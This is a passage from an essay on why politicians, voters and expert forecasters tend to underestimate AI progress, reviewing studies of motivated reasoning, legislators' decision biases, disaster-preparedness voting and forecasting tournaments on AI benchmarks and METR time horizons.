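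The finding became popular, but attempts to repeat it have had mixed results. Matthew Nurse and Will Grant reported a similar pattern in 2020 with data about climate change. In 2021, Emil Persson and colleagues published a preregistered replication, for which they fixed their methods and predictions before collecting the data. They again found that people read the table better when the answer suited their politics, but did not clearly find a wider gap among people with stronger numerical skills. Numerical skill probably does not remove the effect, but the evidence that it makes the effect worse is weak.

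Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand raised a more basic problem in 2020. Kahan's design cannot separate the effect of people's politics from the effect of their prior beliefs, because the two go together. Someone who supports gun control usually also expects it to reduce crime, so a table that contradicts this is surprising as well as unwelcome, and people normally check surprising results more carefully. The same difficulty arises with AI, where a forecast that office work will largely disappear is both hard to believe and unpleasant. The cause matters because better evidence should eventually persuade someone who is surprised, but may not persuade someone who has too much to lose by agreeing.

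### From the laboratory to a real decision

Most of these tasks took a few minutes, and the participants had little or nothing to lose. They could not consult advisers or return a month later to check their estimates. Officials can do both, which could reduce the errors, because a competent adviser would spot a missing exponent or a misread table. But it could also increase them, because a minister who signals which answer is welcome may receive only that answer, and public mistakes are hard to admit. Experiments on student volunteers cannot show which effect is stronger, though researchers have run some similar experiments on politicians. Voters are more like the participants, since a single vote gives them almost no reason to do the calculation.

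This research also doesn't test the absurdity heuristic directly, because none of the classic tasks measures whether a claim strikes people as absurd. The 1979 value of a pollution index is large but not strange. The syllogisms have conclusions that people think are false, such as that some vitamin tablets are not nutritional, but not outlandish. Solution aversion and motivated numeracy concern familiar political disputes. Koehler's reports on extrasensory perception come closest, since many scientists find the idea absurd, but he compared two camps that had argued for years and based their views on more than a feeling of strangeness.

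A direct test of absurdity bias would have to separate strangeness from improbability. Researchers could give one group a dull claim and another a bizarre one, tell both groups that their claim has a 5% chance of being true, and then show them the same series of test results with known error rates. Under Bayes' rule, both groups should finish at the same probability. If the group with the bizarre claim raised or lowered its estimates less, and the gap between the groups kept widening as results came in, that would be absurdity bias in the form Yudkowsky described.

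## Studies of politicians, incentives and elections

A politician who publicly accepts an unwelcome conclusion may face the consequences for years, unlike a volunteer in a laboratory study. If a minister has told parliament that AI will create more jobs than it destroys, taking a forecast of mass unemployment seriously means contradicting that statement, probably in front of the journalists who reported it. The forecast may also clash with the party's programme, or with the plans of a donor who is building data centres. Unelected officials have other things to lose. To take rapid AI progress seriously, a treasury economist would have to question models that assume growth will stay near 2% a year, and colleagues may start to doubt the judgment of anyone who brings up superintelligence at a budget meeting.

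Some officials have incentives to believe forecasts of rapid AI progress. A legislator who has spent a career fighting large technology companies gains an argument from forecasts of dangerous AI, and a general gains one from forecasts that a rival country will build AI weapons first. If incentives alone determined what officials believed, they would accept whichever version of the forecast suited them, and only some of those versions would lead to delay.

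### Disbelief and silence

An official may dismiss a forecast out of sincere doubt, because motivated reasoning has made good evidence look weak. Another may believe the forecast but keep quiet. Both vote the same way, but better evidence would help only with the first.

An official can think a forecast is probably right and still have good reason to say nothing. Suppose officials gain one unit of reputation for warning of a real danger, lose four for raising a false alarm, and lose nothing for staying silent. An official can then expect to gain from speaking up only if they think the forecast is more than 80% likely to be right, so one who thinks it 60% likely keeps quiet. The threshold is higher if the warning works, because a danger that the government has averted leaves no clear evidence that it was real. If that halves the reward, the official has to be about 89% sure. Lyman Briggs seems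 to have made a similar calculation in 1940, when he worried more about a congressional investigation into wasted uranium money than about being slow.

Some people who work on policy describe this pressure. For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people in governments, international bodies, companies and campaign groups whose work covered AI or biotechnology. One, who had left the civil service for a non-governmental organisation, hoped that within a few years it would be possible to discuss threats to humanity's survival with a general without seeming like "a doomsday prepper". Another said that the term "global catastrophic risk" scares senior leaders, and that "tail end risk mitigation" might be closer to the language they already use. Both took the risks seriously and were looking for ways to discuss them without losing their audience. But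 the researchers recruited interviewees through trusted contacts and those contacts' contacts, so the interviews cannot show how many officials hold such views in private.

The experiments on serving politicians mostly test sincere reasoning, because participants answer in private and no voter will hold the answer against them.

### Danish councillors and the private school

In November 2014, Martin Baekgaard and colleagues invited all 2,445 Danish city councillors to take a survey, and 954 did. The results appeared in 2019. The councillors saw tables much like the one about skin cream in Kahan's experiment, showing invented numbers of satisfied and dissatisfied parents at two schools. One school had satisfied 84% of parents and the other 75%, but the councillors had to work out the percentages themselves. Some saw the schools labelled A and B, and others saw them labelled public and private.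 Danish councils decide whether to contract services out to private companies, and councillors disagree strongly about it. A parallel experiment used road maintenance, a less controversial service.

With neutral labels, 73% to 77% of the councillors chose the better performer, regardless of their politics. When the labels were public and private, politics made a large difference. Among councillors with the strongest views, an estimated 84% to 98% answered correctly when the correct answer fit their views, but only 38% to 61% did when it conflicted with them. The lowest-scoring group did worse than chance, which was 50% because there were only two possible answers.

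Baekgaard and colleagues expected more evidence to help. In another experiment, about rehabilitation after injuries, they gave councillors one, three or five sets of results that all favoured the same provider. When the private provider was better, the gap between councillors at the two ideological extremes grew from 28 percentage points with one set of results to 50 with five. Most of the growth came from councillors who liked the answer and became better at finding it, while those who disliked it barely changed. The gap grew by a similar amount when the public provider was better, but that increase was not statistically significant, so it is safer to conclude that extra evidence failed to help than that it did harm.

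One objection to this result is that some councillors may have treated the question as a chance to express an opinion, as partisans often do in surveys when their answers have no consequences. A critic could also argue, as with Kahan's experiment, that the councillors were drawing on what they already knew about public and private services, but this objection is weak here because the researchers had told them that the figures were fictitious and asked them to judge only from those figures.

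The same survey, given to 1,006 Danish citizens, produced broadly similar results, so the councillors' experience with official figures did not protect them. The researchers Christensen and Moynihan describe how people, including politicians, play down information that does not support the conclusion they want. In their experiments, politicians who had to justify their evaluations relied more on their prior attitudes and less on the data.

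### Legislators compared with citizens

Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, gave the same standard decision problems to members of parliament in Belgium, Canada and Israel and to samples of citizens. About 150 legislators took the first problem, on a disease outbreak, and 300 to 400 took the others. The results are in the study's *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”*.

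| Problem | Legislators | Citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Chose a gamble over a certain result in a disease outbreak, when the text described gains | 41% | 36% |
| Chose the same gamble when the text described losses | 80% | 71% |
| Voted to extend a loan programme that had lost money | 84% | 71% |
| Chose whichever economic plan the text called existing policy | 67% | 64% |
| Average sum in two years that they preferred to $10 million in six months | $14.3 million | $14.6 million |

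Rewording the disease problem changed legislators' choices by 39 points and citizens' by 35. An official's view of an AI policy might therefore depend on whether an adviser describes the lives it would save or the deaths it would not prevent.

Sheffer and his colleagues conclude that politicians are at least as prone to these errors as everyone else, and they emphasise the loan programme, where the difference was largest. They treat a vote to extend it as letting past losses justify more spending. But in the scenario, the department projects that spending another $100 million will recover that sum and everything the programme has lost, so anyone who believes the projection should vote to extend. If past losses were driving the votes, larger losses should have produced more support, yet 81% of legislators voted to extend after a loss of $200 million and 86% after a loss of $50 million. Legislators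 may trust officials' projections more than citizens do. If so, government departments' beliefs about AI matter a great deal, because politicians will tend to accept them.

The two groups were about equally patient, though neither was very patient. Requiring at least $14.3 million in two years to give up $10 million in six months implies discounting the future by roughly 27% a year. At that rate, a dollar of benefit ten years away is worth about nine cents today. The 27% figure is a little too high because the sums offered went up in steps, and it excludes participants who gave inconsistent answers. Reminding legislators of an election made no significant difference.

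### Officials who changed their minds

Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, measured how people revise an estimate when they see new research. They recruited 400 people at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and offices, and by video call. About a fifth were policymakers, mostly programme officers and mid-level ministry staff, and the rest were researchers and aid-agency staff. Participants assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a programme, such as cash payments to families that keep their children in school. They then saw new results and assigned the probabilities again.

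Under Bayes' rule, if the uncertainties have the usual bell shape, the revision should follow

new estimate = old estimate + k × (new result − old estimate)

where k is the variance of the old estimate divided by the sum of its variance and the new result's variance. Suppose an official expects a programme to raise school enrolment by 2 percentage points and a study reports 5. If the official's estimate and the study are equally uncertain, k is one half and the new estimate is 3.5. If the official's standard deviation is only half the study's, k falls to 0.2 and the new estimate is 2.6.

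Vivalt and Coville found that participants revised their beliefs more after good news than after bad news, and paid too little attention to how precise a result was. In their setting, the two biases could make people expect nearly 10% more from a programme than Bayes' rule would justify, and make their range of likely effects 31% too narrow. The study found no statistically significant evidence that policymakers were more biased than researchers, but policymakers started out more confident despite knowing less about the programmes.

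This could explain slow recognition of AI progress without the absurdity heuristic. An official who starts with a confident view will change it only a little with each new result, even if they read the results as fairly as a researcher would.

Vivalt and Coville also found that participants paid more attention to precision when they saw sample sizes instead of confidence intervals. Someone briefing a ministry on METR's time horizons might therefore do better to state how few of the longest tasks METR had timed people on than to show an error bar.

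*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) gives the most encouraging results. In one experiment, 764 Brazilian municipal officials, mostly mayors, estimated how much a programme for young children would improve test scores. They could then learn what a real study had found by giving up tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36. Most of those who learned the result moved their estimates towards it, and moved further when the study was large, but about a quarter did not change their estimates. The researchers found little sign that the officials favoured results they already agreed with, though the experiment was not precise enough to rule it out.

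The other, longer experiment began at a convention attended by the mayors of 1,818 municipalities. The researchers invited a random half of them to a 45-minute session on sending taxpayers reminder letters, which earlier trials had shown to increase payment. About 38% of those invited came. Between 15 and 24 months later, 32% of the municipalities in the uninvited group were using such letters, and attending the session had raised the chance that a municipality used them by 10 percentage points. Mayors who could not run for re-election were as likely as the others to attend and to adopt the letters.

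The Danish and Brazilian results are easy to reconcile. The Brazilian mayors learned about reminder letters, which are cheap, bring in money and offend no party, whereas the Danish councillors read about one of the main disputes in Danish local politics. Hjort and colleagues also worked through an association that the mayors already trusted. When officials have little to lose by believing a finding, lack of information seems to be an obstacle, and giving them the information works.

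### What voters reward after a flood

Even an official who accepts a warning needs voters to tolerate the cost of acting on it. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, looked for such tolerance in 3,141 American counties across the presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They sorted federal spending in each county into relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood protection and training for firefighters. They compared each county with itself over time, so that its usual party loyalty could not distort the result, and removed nationwide swings.

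The president's party gained votes where the government spent more on disaster relief. Spending on preparedness had no effect on votes, on average, although it did far more good. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparedness prevented more than $7 of damage within a single election cycle, and about $15 over all future years. These estimates are averages for the money spent in those years, so they do not show that additional spending would have prevented as much damage per dollar.

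Several things could explain this. Relief often reaches individual households as cheques, while preparedness usually protects everyone a little. Television crews film rescues but not drainage works. The benefits of preparedness may also arrive under a later president, and voters have to imagine how much worse the flood would otherwise have been to notice them.

The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises a later study, published in 2022 by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor. It found that voters want more money for both preparedness and relief, while legislators remain more willing to fund relief. This can be true alongside the earlier finding, since people may tell a researcher that they favour flood defences and then vote on something else. But if the study is right, some legislators underestimate their voters' support for spending on preparedness.

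Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes a study by Bechtel and Mannino which suggests that living through disasters doesn't make people more eager to prepare for them. People in fire-prone parts of northern California or on hurricane coasts were no more willing to pay for preparedness than people with little exposure to disasters. Bechtel and Mannino attribute opposition to missing information and misconceptions. The lack of difference between the groups is some evidence against the view that societies respond once they can see a threat. People who lived through disasters may have seen the government send aid afterwards and concluded that aid is what works.

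Governments sometimes act on such experience. In late 2019, one of Nathan and Hyams's interviewees recalled that the United States rethought homeland security only after September 11, 2001, and feared that the world would treat pandemics the same way.

### Impatience or distrust

Voters who ignore preparedness may be impatient, or they may doubt that the benefits will ever arrive, and a single choice isn't enough to tell which. Someone who discounts the future by 5% a year values $100 in ten years at about $61 today. A perfectly patient person who sees a 61% chance of getting the $100 also values it at $61.

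The political scientists Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews tried to separate impatience from doubt in survey experiments on Americans, published in 2012. Support for a policy fell when its benefits lay further in the future, and they traced this mainly to doubt that the benefits would arrive, and much less to impatience. In later work they found that people were more willing to pay for public investment when they trusted the institution that would carry it out. This matters for AI policy because a government can do little about voters' impatience, but it could reduce their doubt by giving the job to a body they trust, or by choosing measures that show some result within a year or two.

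Politicians also act on their own theories about voters. Sheffer, Loewen and Lucas (2023), in *Long-term policymaking and politicians' beliefs about voters*, asked more than 1,500 Canadian local politicians about an imaginary bridge in very poor repair. Quick repairs would keep it open for another ten years. A new bridge would last at least 60 years but take five to build, with heavy traffic in the meantime. In every year of the survey, most politicians chose the new bridge. Rewording the question to stress longer commutes and residents' frustration lowered support for the new bridge by about 12 points.

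In the 2022 survey, 48% of the politicians thought that voters focus on the short term, 35% thought that they focus on the long term, and 17% were in between. Those who thought voters were short-sighted were 16 percentage points less likely to choose the new bridge. This is only a correlation, and politicians who prefer quick repairs may like to think that voters agree with them. The time until the next election made no detectable difference, contrary to the usual complaint about electoral cycles. However, Canadian local politicians usually win re-election, so most of them may have felt safe. Traffic jams are also a mild penalty compared with the loss of jobs or investment that some AI policies might cause.

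### How a warning sounds to an official

In a 2025 essay, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described the problem from the official's side. He imagined a senior policymaker who thinks about a land war in Europe while making coffee, about inflation and a trade crisis over breakfast, and about a looming conflict between the United States and China on the way to work. After a classified briefing on seventeen groups that are planning attacks, an earnest young person with a PhD comes in and says that "something akin to god is coming in two years" and that everybody will die unless the policymaker deals with it now.

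Clark takes the danger seriously, but he complains that people who share his fears often don't realise how crazy they sound. He then imagines that the policymaker does everything the visitor asks. At best, this averts or delays a catastrophe that most people never knew about and only a minority of the rest believed in, so voters have no reason to be grateful. Unlike Healy and Malhotra's voters, who had floods in other years for comparison, they have no earlier case to judge by. The visitor thanks the policymaker, but adds that these were the minimum steps needed to buy time and that the danger has grown since they last spoke.

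The essay is an illustration by someone whose company builds the technology, but Nathan and Hyams's interviews suggest the same thing. One interviewee compared lawmakers to single parents with three jobs, who have no time to think about anything except the next thing. An official this busy could fail to prioritise the warning even without finding it absurd.

One reader of Clark's essay replied that ideas can stop sounding crazy very quickly. By the reader's estimate, staying at home to avoid COVID-19 went from a crazy idea to the default within about two weeks. The reader advised having policies ready for a similar change of mood about AI, and continuing to talk to officials in the meantime, since an idea may sound less strange the fourth time they hear it.

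In *Most policymakers cannot feel a higher sense of urgency*, Seifert thinks that raising the alarm more loudly with a busy official, as many campaigners would, often backfires. He was answering an acquaintance who wanted him to tell diplomats that humanity could be over in two or three years. Officials, he says, constantly hear such warnings from thousands of scientists who support dozens of causes with detailed forecasts and famous signatures. They take their priorities from two to five confidants, or from a team of perhaps 15 to 50 people. Teams that dropped their plans whenever an outsider called for urgent action would soon fall apart, so the ones that last have learned to resist such calls.

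Seifert recommends helping officials with their current work. An official who has to get something approved next week wants help with that and has no immediate use for a proposal for an international treaty. Helping builds trust, which may later allow a longer conversation about threats and solutions. He thinks many key people are already worried about AI but lack a clear idea of what could go wrong and what to do about it.

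He bases his advice on experience and offers no data, but the Brazilian experiment fits it well, since the mayors heard about one easy policy from an organisation they knew. A story from Nathan and Hyams also fits. An interviewee persuaded a senior aide in Congress to change a few words in a directive, which sent a significant sum to research on the ethics of a catastrophic risk. According to the interviewee, the member of Congress did not really care about the subject or understand it, so the government acted without the politician being convinced of the risk.

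The weakness of Seifert's advice is that trust takes time to build. If AI capabilities double every few months, the systems will be very different by the time an adviser has spent two years becoming useful and raises the subject. Seifert concedes that most institutions change course only after a harsh shock, and that outsiders should press hard only where they can accept losing the relationship. People who expect transformative AI within two or three years may decide that they can accept that loss.

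### From bridges and floods to AI

None of the experiments above asked politicians to judge a claim that they found absurd. The closest is a study of 211 Dutch local politicians by Sjoerd Stolwijk and Barbara Vis, who tested for the representativeness heuristic, which Yudkowsky thought was the reverse of the absurdity heuristic. The politicians made the conjunction error, rating a detailed story as more probable than one of its parts. For example, someone might think a blackout caused by a cyberattack is more likely next year than a blackout from any cause. The same shortcut could lead people to underestimate the probability of a bare forecast of transformative AI and overestimate that of a vivid, detailed scenario.

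The Danish result should apply to AI wherever the parties have taken opposite sides on it, because the result depended on a label that councillors already had feelings about. Where the parties have not taken sides, AI progress is more like the topics in the Brazilian experiment, and officials may read the evidence fairly. One of Nathan and Hyams's interviewees said that it is rarely possible to make a difference once political positions have become fixed. That is a reason to show officials measurements of AI capabilities before accepting them becomes a sign of party loyalty.

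Voters will probably neglect preparedness for AI too, and may neglect it more than they do for floods. Floods recur, so researchers could compare damage before and after preparedness spending and estimate what each dollar was worth. Nobody can do that for a disaster that has never happened, and voters would find the value of preparing even harder to judge than researchers would. If voters treat AI as they treat floods, they will reward a government for sending money to people who have lost their jobs to AI, but give it little credit for preventing other losses.

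The Brazilian result is the hardest to extend to AI. Mayors adopted reminder letters after hearing about trials that measured the letters' effect. Nakajima (2021) found that American education officials prefer large studies and studies from places like their own. No place has yet been through transformative AI, so officials who prefer studies from similar places will find none. This is less of a problem for modest policies. Governments can try a testing requirement for new AI models on a few companies and measure its effect, as researchers did with reminder letters, but they cannot run such a trial of a treaty to prevent a catastrophe.

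## Forecasting tournaments on AI progress

Politicians may doubt fast AI progress to protect their careers, and voters may never have looked into it. Most of these reasons do not apply in forecasting tournaments, where participants know the subject or have a good record of predicting events, organisers reward accuracy, and nobody is seeking votes. If participants also underestimate AI progress, politics cannot be the whole explanation.

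### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores forecasts from a contest the institute held from June to October 2022, ending a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 169 participants were superforecasters, whom the institute chose for their unusually accurate records in earlier competitions, and experts on threats such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They earned rewards for accurate forecasts and for persuading each other.

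By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities participants gave to four AI results that later occurred.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
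| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On the logarithmic score used earlier, the superforecasters lose 5.4 points on the Olympiad result and the experts lose 3.5, while someone who didn't know and said 50% would have lost 1. The same improvements in language models raised all four scores in the table, so the results are closer to one large surprise than to four. Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities gives about 1 chance in 32,000 of all four results, but that figure would be right only if the results were independent.

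The same forecasters overestimated progress in green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. So the participants did not underestimate new technology in general. The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters on both subjects, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on green technology. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

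Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule would have failed badly on the AI benchmarks, but a sceptic who applied it to every question would still have had a better record than most of the experts.

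The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. It may have been slightly more accurate than predicting no change, but it was no better than extending the trend. A sample of educated members of the public did much worse than the participants, by a gap as large as that between an average participant and one at the 3rd percentile.

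Accuracy on these short-term questions was also not correlated with any particular view of the long-term dangers, so an official would have learned almost nothing about the likelihood of catastrophe by asking the forecasters with the best short-term records.

### A panel that answers every month

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the institute's next project, a panel known as LEAP that began in June 2025. The panel started with 339 experts from computer science, economics, the AI industry and policy organisations. About 60 superforecasters and 1,000 members of the public answer the same questions. Arvind Narayanan, who argues that AI is a normal technology, co-wrote the paper, and Open Philanthropy funded part of the work.

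One question uses a scale of technological impact that the writer Nate Silver devised. Credit cards are level 7, electricity is level 8, agriculture and the industrial revolution are level 9, and the rise of humans is level 10. Transformative AI would therefore be level 9 or above. In mid-2025, experts gave a 32% chance that AI would reach that level by 2040, and the public gave 22%.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked again between April 20 and May 11, 2026, and reported the answers in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Experts now gave levels 9 and 10 a combined probability of 35%, and superforecasters gave them 31.5%. Among people who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts, from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, and from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public.

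These are small changes for nine months in which AI advanced quickly. Panelists who had expected the advances had no reason to change their forecasts, but many had not expected them. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best model in 2026 would solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems, rising to 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five when the median expert had expected about two in 2026. This is limited evidence of how well the panelists forecast, but the result came about five years earlier than predicted, which is a large error.

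The panel takes radical change seriously. A 35% chance of something like another industrial revolution within 14 years is high enough that a government that believed it would probably act differently. For its question on AGI, the institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional at 90% or more of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

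In one of the panel's best-known results, experts forecast that 23% of panelists would choose the "rapid" scenario in 2030, in which AI can match or surpass the best human minds. The original paper reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. But someone who felt sure that progress would be moderate, and expected about a quarter of the panel to disagree, could also have answered 23%. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* thanked the institute for correcting its description after readers objected.

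The public expected less progress than the experts on most questions. The median expert thought AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the median member of the public said 10%. To check whether careless answers explained the gap, Murphy and colleagues compared members of the public who had forecast well in other studies with those who had forecast badly. Neither group consistently expected more progress than the other.

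### When AI will manage an eight-hour task

The spring 2026 survey also asked about METR's time horizon, but at the stricter standard of 80% success. The best figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. Participants predicted what it would be at the end of 2026 and in which year it would reach eight hours.

Their answers to the two questions are hard to reconcile. The middle columns of this table extend each group's own forecast for 2026, first by repeated doubling and then by adding the same number of hours each month.

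| Group | Forecast for end of 2026 | Eight hours, if doubling continues | Eight hours, on a straight line | Median year the group gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2027 | 2028 | 2028 |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
| Public | 3 hours | End of 2027 | 2029 | 2037 |

For 2026, all three groups expected growth close to METR's long-run trend, with a doubling every seven or eight months. For later years, the superforecasters' date matched a straight-line extrapolation, and the other groups' dates were later still. This looks like exponential growth bias, but there are other explanations. A median date allows for the chance that progress stalls, and the typical answers to two questions may come from different people. Still, the public's date requires progress to slow almost to a halt after 2026.

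On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR estimated the 80% time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was already above the public's forecast for the end of the year and not far below the other two forecasts.

In METR's next big update, published on November 20, 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe capabilities that are also getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length still doubles every 3.6 months. METR's headline figures are normally for 50% success, so the working-week figure does not settle the panel's question about 80% success. If the 80% horizon also doubled every 3.6 months after May,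 it would have been about 11 hours by late November. Models have therefore probably reached the eight-hour mark or are close to it, about two years ahead of the superforecasters' date and more than a decade ahead of the public's.

How much this matters depends on what a time horizon measures. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The human completion times come from skilled people new to the project, who take longer than people who work on it every day. In May, METR warned that its tasks at the time could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, adds that the same proportional increase in time horizon is not always equally hard to achieve. Going from 3 minutes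 to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so the early part of METR's curve made progress look faster than it was.

In the November update, the models did worse on work that requires judgment. The models designed new tests for AI systems, but METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

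The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that people who extend METR's curve expect far too much. He uses figures that OpenAI and Google have published on their own staff's use of AI. Models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam's adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Estimates on METR's scale were about nine hours and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long. He also says that *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI rapidly takes over AI research, overestimates the length of real tasks AI can complete by a factor of more than 100.

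Part of the gap Naam found comes from how people count the time. He acknowledges that an expert may finish one of METR's tasks up to ten times as fast as the people METR timed. Allowing for the full factor of ten would shrink the gap to a factor of three or four. The rest is a real difference between tidy tests and ordinary work, which matters to an official who wants to know when AI will change office work. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict, and this is harder to attribute to how the time is counted. Some readers of the forecasts may therefore have expected too much of AI at work, even though the forecasters underestimated how well it would do on tests.

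### The Millennium Prize question

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven famous problems. Only Grigori Perelman has earned the prize so far, for his proof of the Poincaré conjecture, which he began releasing in 2002. Between August 18 and September 15, 2025, LEAP asked for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the other six. The median expert gave 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

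On November 20, 2026, about 14 months after the survey closed, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had worked on it with Claude, which he said far outpaced him near the end. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets computers check each step, and independent checkers certified it the next day. It may not have been the first of the seven Millennium Prize Problems to be solved with AI. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), OpenAI had released a solution to another, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September.

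Whether the forecasters were wrong depends partly on the question's wording. It requires credible reports by Clay that somebody has found a solution, but Clay does not have to award the prize. If people found the solution with AI's help, most of a panel of five specialists must also agree that the AI's contribution was original, important and probably impossible without AI. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Clay's president, Martin Bridson, called the proof "an announcement of historic significance" but had not decided about the prize, whose rules he said came from "a pre-AI era". If Clay confirms the solution by the end of 2027, the earliest version of the question resolves as yes.

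Many forecasters assumed that Clay would apply its prize rules first. These require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians (Techno-Science, *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*, 2026). Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. He gave 2% for 2027 almost entirely because of the two-year wait, and he calls finding such a detail "super satisfying" in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

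A low number for 2027 may therefore reflect Clay's procedures more than doubt about AI. The 2030 forecasts are more informative. With a two-year wait, a solution has to appear in print by the end of 2028 to count. An expert who applied this rule and answered 20% therefore thought that AI would very probably not help produce one by then, but two such solutions arrived in the autumn of 2026.

Other questions about the same problems produced quite different forecasts. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, asked in *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) when an AI operating independently would solve one of the problems and have the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. The median forecast from 17 forecasters was December 2035. Alpöge guided Claude's work, so his proof might not count for this question.

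### A survey of people who expected fast progress

In a survey by AI Digest, 421 people forecast AI progress for 2025, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, scored their answers. Most of them expected rapid progress, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
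| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
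| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasters were nearly exact on two benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. They had an easier task than the participants in the 2022 tournament, because they forecast one year ahead rather than about three. Some also answered after OpenAI announced its o3 model, which had raised the FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. Before the announcement, the median FrontierMath forecast was well below the eventual result, and afterwards it was slightly above.

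Participants' largest underestimate was of revenue. Many said they had assumed it would double or triple in a year. Epoch AI calculates that it grew about 4.8-fold from a corrected starting point. Participants could also give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer, but only 58% of the revenue ranges did.

Some of these forecasters expected job losses and worries about safety to push AI up the public's list of national problems during 2025, but its ranking hardly changed. People who follow AI closely seem to have overestimated how soon everyone else, including voters, would notice.

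Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 made bolder predictions about benchmarks than the rest, but were no more accurate. Their average score was slightly lower, though the difference could easily be chance. This fits the view that discounting radical forecasts is reasonable, at least over a single year and among people who all take AI seriously. The 2022 tournament is evidence against that view, since the more sceptical group's forecasts about AI were less accurate.

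### Absurdity, base rates or a hard problem

Forecasters could have underestimated AI progress because fast progress sounded absurd, because they relied on how often similar advances had happened before, or because nobody could have predicted it. The reasons they wrote for their Millennium Prize forecasts help to distinguish between these explanations.

Many people with low forecasts cited base rates. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in 25 years, or 4% a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one more solution within t years is

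1 − e^(−0.04t)

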